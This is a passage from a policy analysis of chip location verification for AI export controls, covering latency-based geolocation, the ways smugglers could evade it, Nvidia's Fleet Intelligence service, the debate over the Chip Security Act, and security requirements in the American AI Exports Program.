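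The same result would be much less useful in the Gulf, because the area within 1,000 km of Abu Dhabi includes a large part of Iran. The Iranian mainland is less than 250 km from Abu Dhabi, so the reply would have to arrive within about 2 milliseconds to exclude it. That assumes the signal travels by ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a fast radio link could increase each distance limit by half. The Singapore result would still exclude Hainan, but a 2-millisecond reply in Abu Dhabi would no longer exclude Iran.

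Several landmarks give a better estimate because the chip must be where their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this method and notes that greater accuracy matters most near the border of a restricted country. Cables rarely run in straight lines and computers take time to respond, so a landmark normally overestimates the distance. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius, so it helps to put the landmark close to the data centre.

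### Delay and stolen keys

An operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore takes a fast reply to show that the chip is near the landmark, but draws no conclusion about location from a slow one, which could come from a chip in China or from a nearby chip on a congested network.

Regulators then have to decide what to do about slow replies. If they treat each one as a sign of smuggling, they will investigate many network faults, but if they ignore them, a smuggler can avoid detection by adding delay. A sensible compromise would be to require a fast reply within a set number of days and inspect the site if none arrives. When a chip never replies, the regulator still knows which site to visit, though not where the chip has gone.

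A smuggler can't fool the check by leaving a relay in Malaysia that forwards requests to a chip in China, because the longer journey delays the reply. Stealing the chip's key is much more dangerous, because a small computer in Malaysia with a copy of the key can answer every request on time while the chip trains models in Shenzhen. The tamper detection and confidential computing that protect model weights can also make the key harder to steal, but they have the same weakness against someone who has the chip in a laboratory.

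Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences that certain calculations reveal. The manufacturer would record this "fingerprint" before sale. To check the chip's location later, a trusted server would time how long the chip takes to repeat the calculation and respond. A stolen key would not be enough to pass this check. However, the server would have to allow for the time the calculation takes, and any uncertainty about that time would make the location less precise.

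Even a perfect location check wouldn't reveal who was renting the chip, so operators would still need the customer checks in the remote-access rule.

### Tests and products in 2025 and 2026

According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, but a secure, automated version will probably need a firmware update from the manufacturer. In tests reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timing located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and an older V100 to within 298 km where the nearest usable landmark was farther away. The method relies on a physical fingerprint and works on rented chips without the manufacturer's keys, but its guarantees are weaker and suit operators willing to cooperate.

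Nvidia has the most widely used product. In late 2025 it was privately demonstrating optional software that estimated a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers (TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). Its Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the operator installs a program that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. Cryptographic proof that the chips are genuine is available for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for older Hopper chips such as the H100.

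On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The requirement probably covers G42's cloud company, Core42, but not the foreign sites of Microsoft or Oracle. Nvidia set this condition as a supplier, so BIS can fine a company for breaking it only if the breach also violates the export rules.

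Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*) or a start date for the software requirement (Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026)).

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, but by one estimate smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone (Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*). The number of chips covered also doesn't measure how many smuggled chips the service would catch. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At that accuracy, they can distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, but not a data centre from a warehouse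 in the next district.

*5G CATS* (2026) points out that Nvidia's service only reports a location and leaves enforcement to exporters, regulators or inspectors. The paper proposes an added chip that uses the 5G mobile network and can act against a device in the wrong place. This would be a stronger measure against smuggling, but it needs new hardware, and a foreign customer would have good reason to worry about who could trigger it, especially during a war.

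### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia argued publicly against the bill largely through the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group it belongs to. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

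Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia's later conduct supports it. Nvidia requires its foreign customers to install location software, so it can hardly claim that basic tracking is impossible. It could still argue that the software isn't reliable enough for a legal requirement that carries penalties. The bill partly addresses this objection by allowing audits and attestations instead.

A second objection is that location features could frighten customers. China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether the features might give the United States a backdoor into secure systems, and Nvidia firmly denies that they would. Security specialists cited by TRT World think location checks can work without exposing customers' data. The bill's supporters can also point to its clauses on kill switches and cybersecurity. But Huizenga's text only means that the law does not *direct* Commerce to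 require a kill switch, so foreign buyers might reasonably want an explicit ban.

Supporters mainly point to the value of the chips. FDD Action (2026), a group campaigning for the bill, quotes former official Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Brian Mast, chairman of the House committee that passed the bill, said exporters need confidence that chips will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). These are good reasons to look for smuggled chips, but not evidence that timing checks will find them.

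The practical case for the bill is stronger. Checks could have given BIS evidence about Megaspeed long before the agency acted, or supported Megaspeed's denial if its chips had kept responding from Malaysia. They would also help inspectors choose which sites to visit. According to *5G CATS*, CSET considers location checks and physical inspections the most feasible combination.

### Security in the American AI Exports Program

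The American AI Exports Program promotes packages of American AI products to other countries. On 23 July 2025, Donald Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to create the program, and the department launched it on 21 October (Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*). A week later, the Department of Commerce (2025) asked for public comments on how the program should work, including on national security regulations.

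In April 2026 the department issued its call for proposals, International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. It invited groups of companies to offer a "full-stack" package, meaning one that includes everything from chips to finished applications. The International Trade Administration lists these required parts:

- hardware for AI
- data pipelines and labelling systems
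- AI models and systems
- security and cybersecurity measures for those models and systems
- applications for particular industries or tasks

A package must therefore include security, but the list does not specify how much. One consortium could offer RAND's SL3 and another ordinary network monitoring, and both would have something to list under security. Steptoe's summary of the executive order classes security systems as software, alongside the models, which suggests a product for the customer more than a duty to guard the building. CyberScoop also noted that the order did not specify its security "measures".

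The call for proposals is more specific about the business plan than about security. Proposals must describe the consortium, the package, the target markets, and the business and operational model, according to MeriTalk. A consortium could learn little in advance from the published list about whether it would need vetted guards or an outside assessor. Applicants could still explain their security in detail under those headings, and officials could demand more before approving a package.

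Approved packages may receive government help with promotion, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal finance (Pillsbury 2026). Commerce could use these benefits to set a common minimum security standard. For example, it could give priority only to packages that meet the FedRAMP High baseline from the repealed Diffusion Rule, and require an annual assessment while the government promotes them. Where the chips need an export licence, its conditions could add further duties. A consortium in the UAE led by one of the eight exempt American companies might not need a licence, so the terms of approval would matter more there.

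The deadline for proposals was 30 June 2026. The call and the legal commentary on it were published before any approvals, so they do not show whether an approved package has published security terms. Such terms would need to cover where the model weights are stored, who can copy them and who checks the operator's claims, because the heading in the call does not specify any of this.
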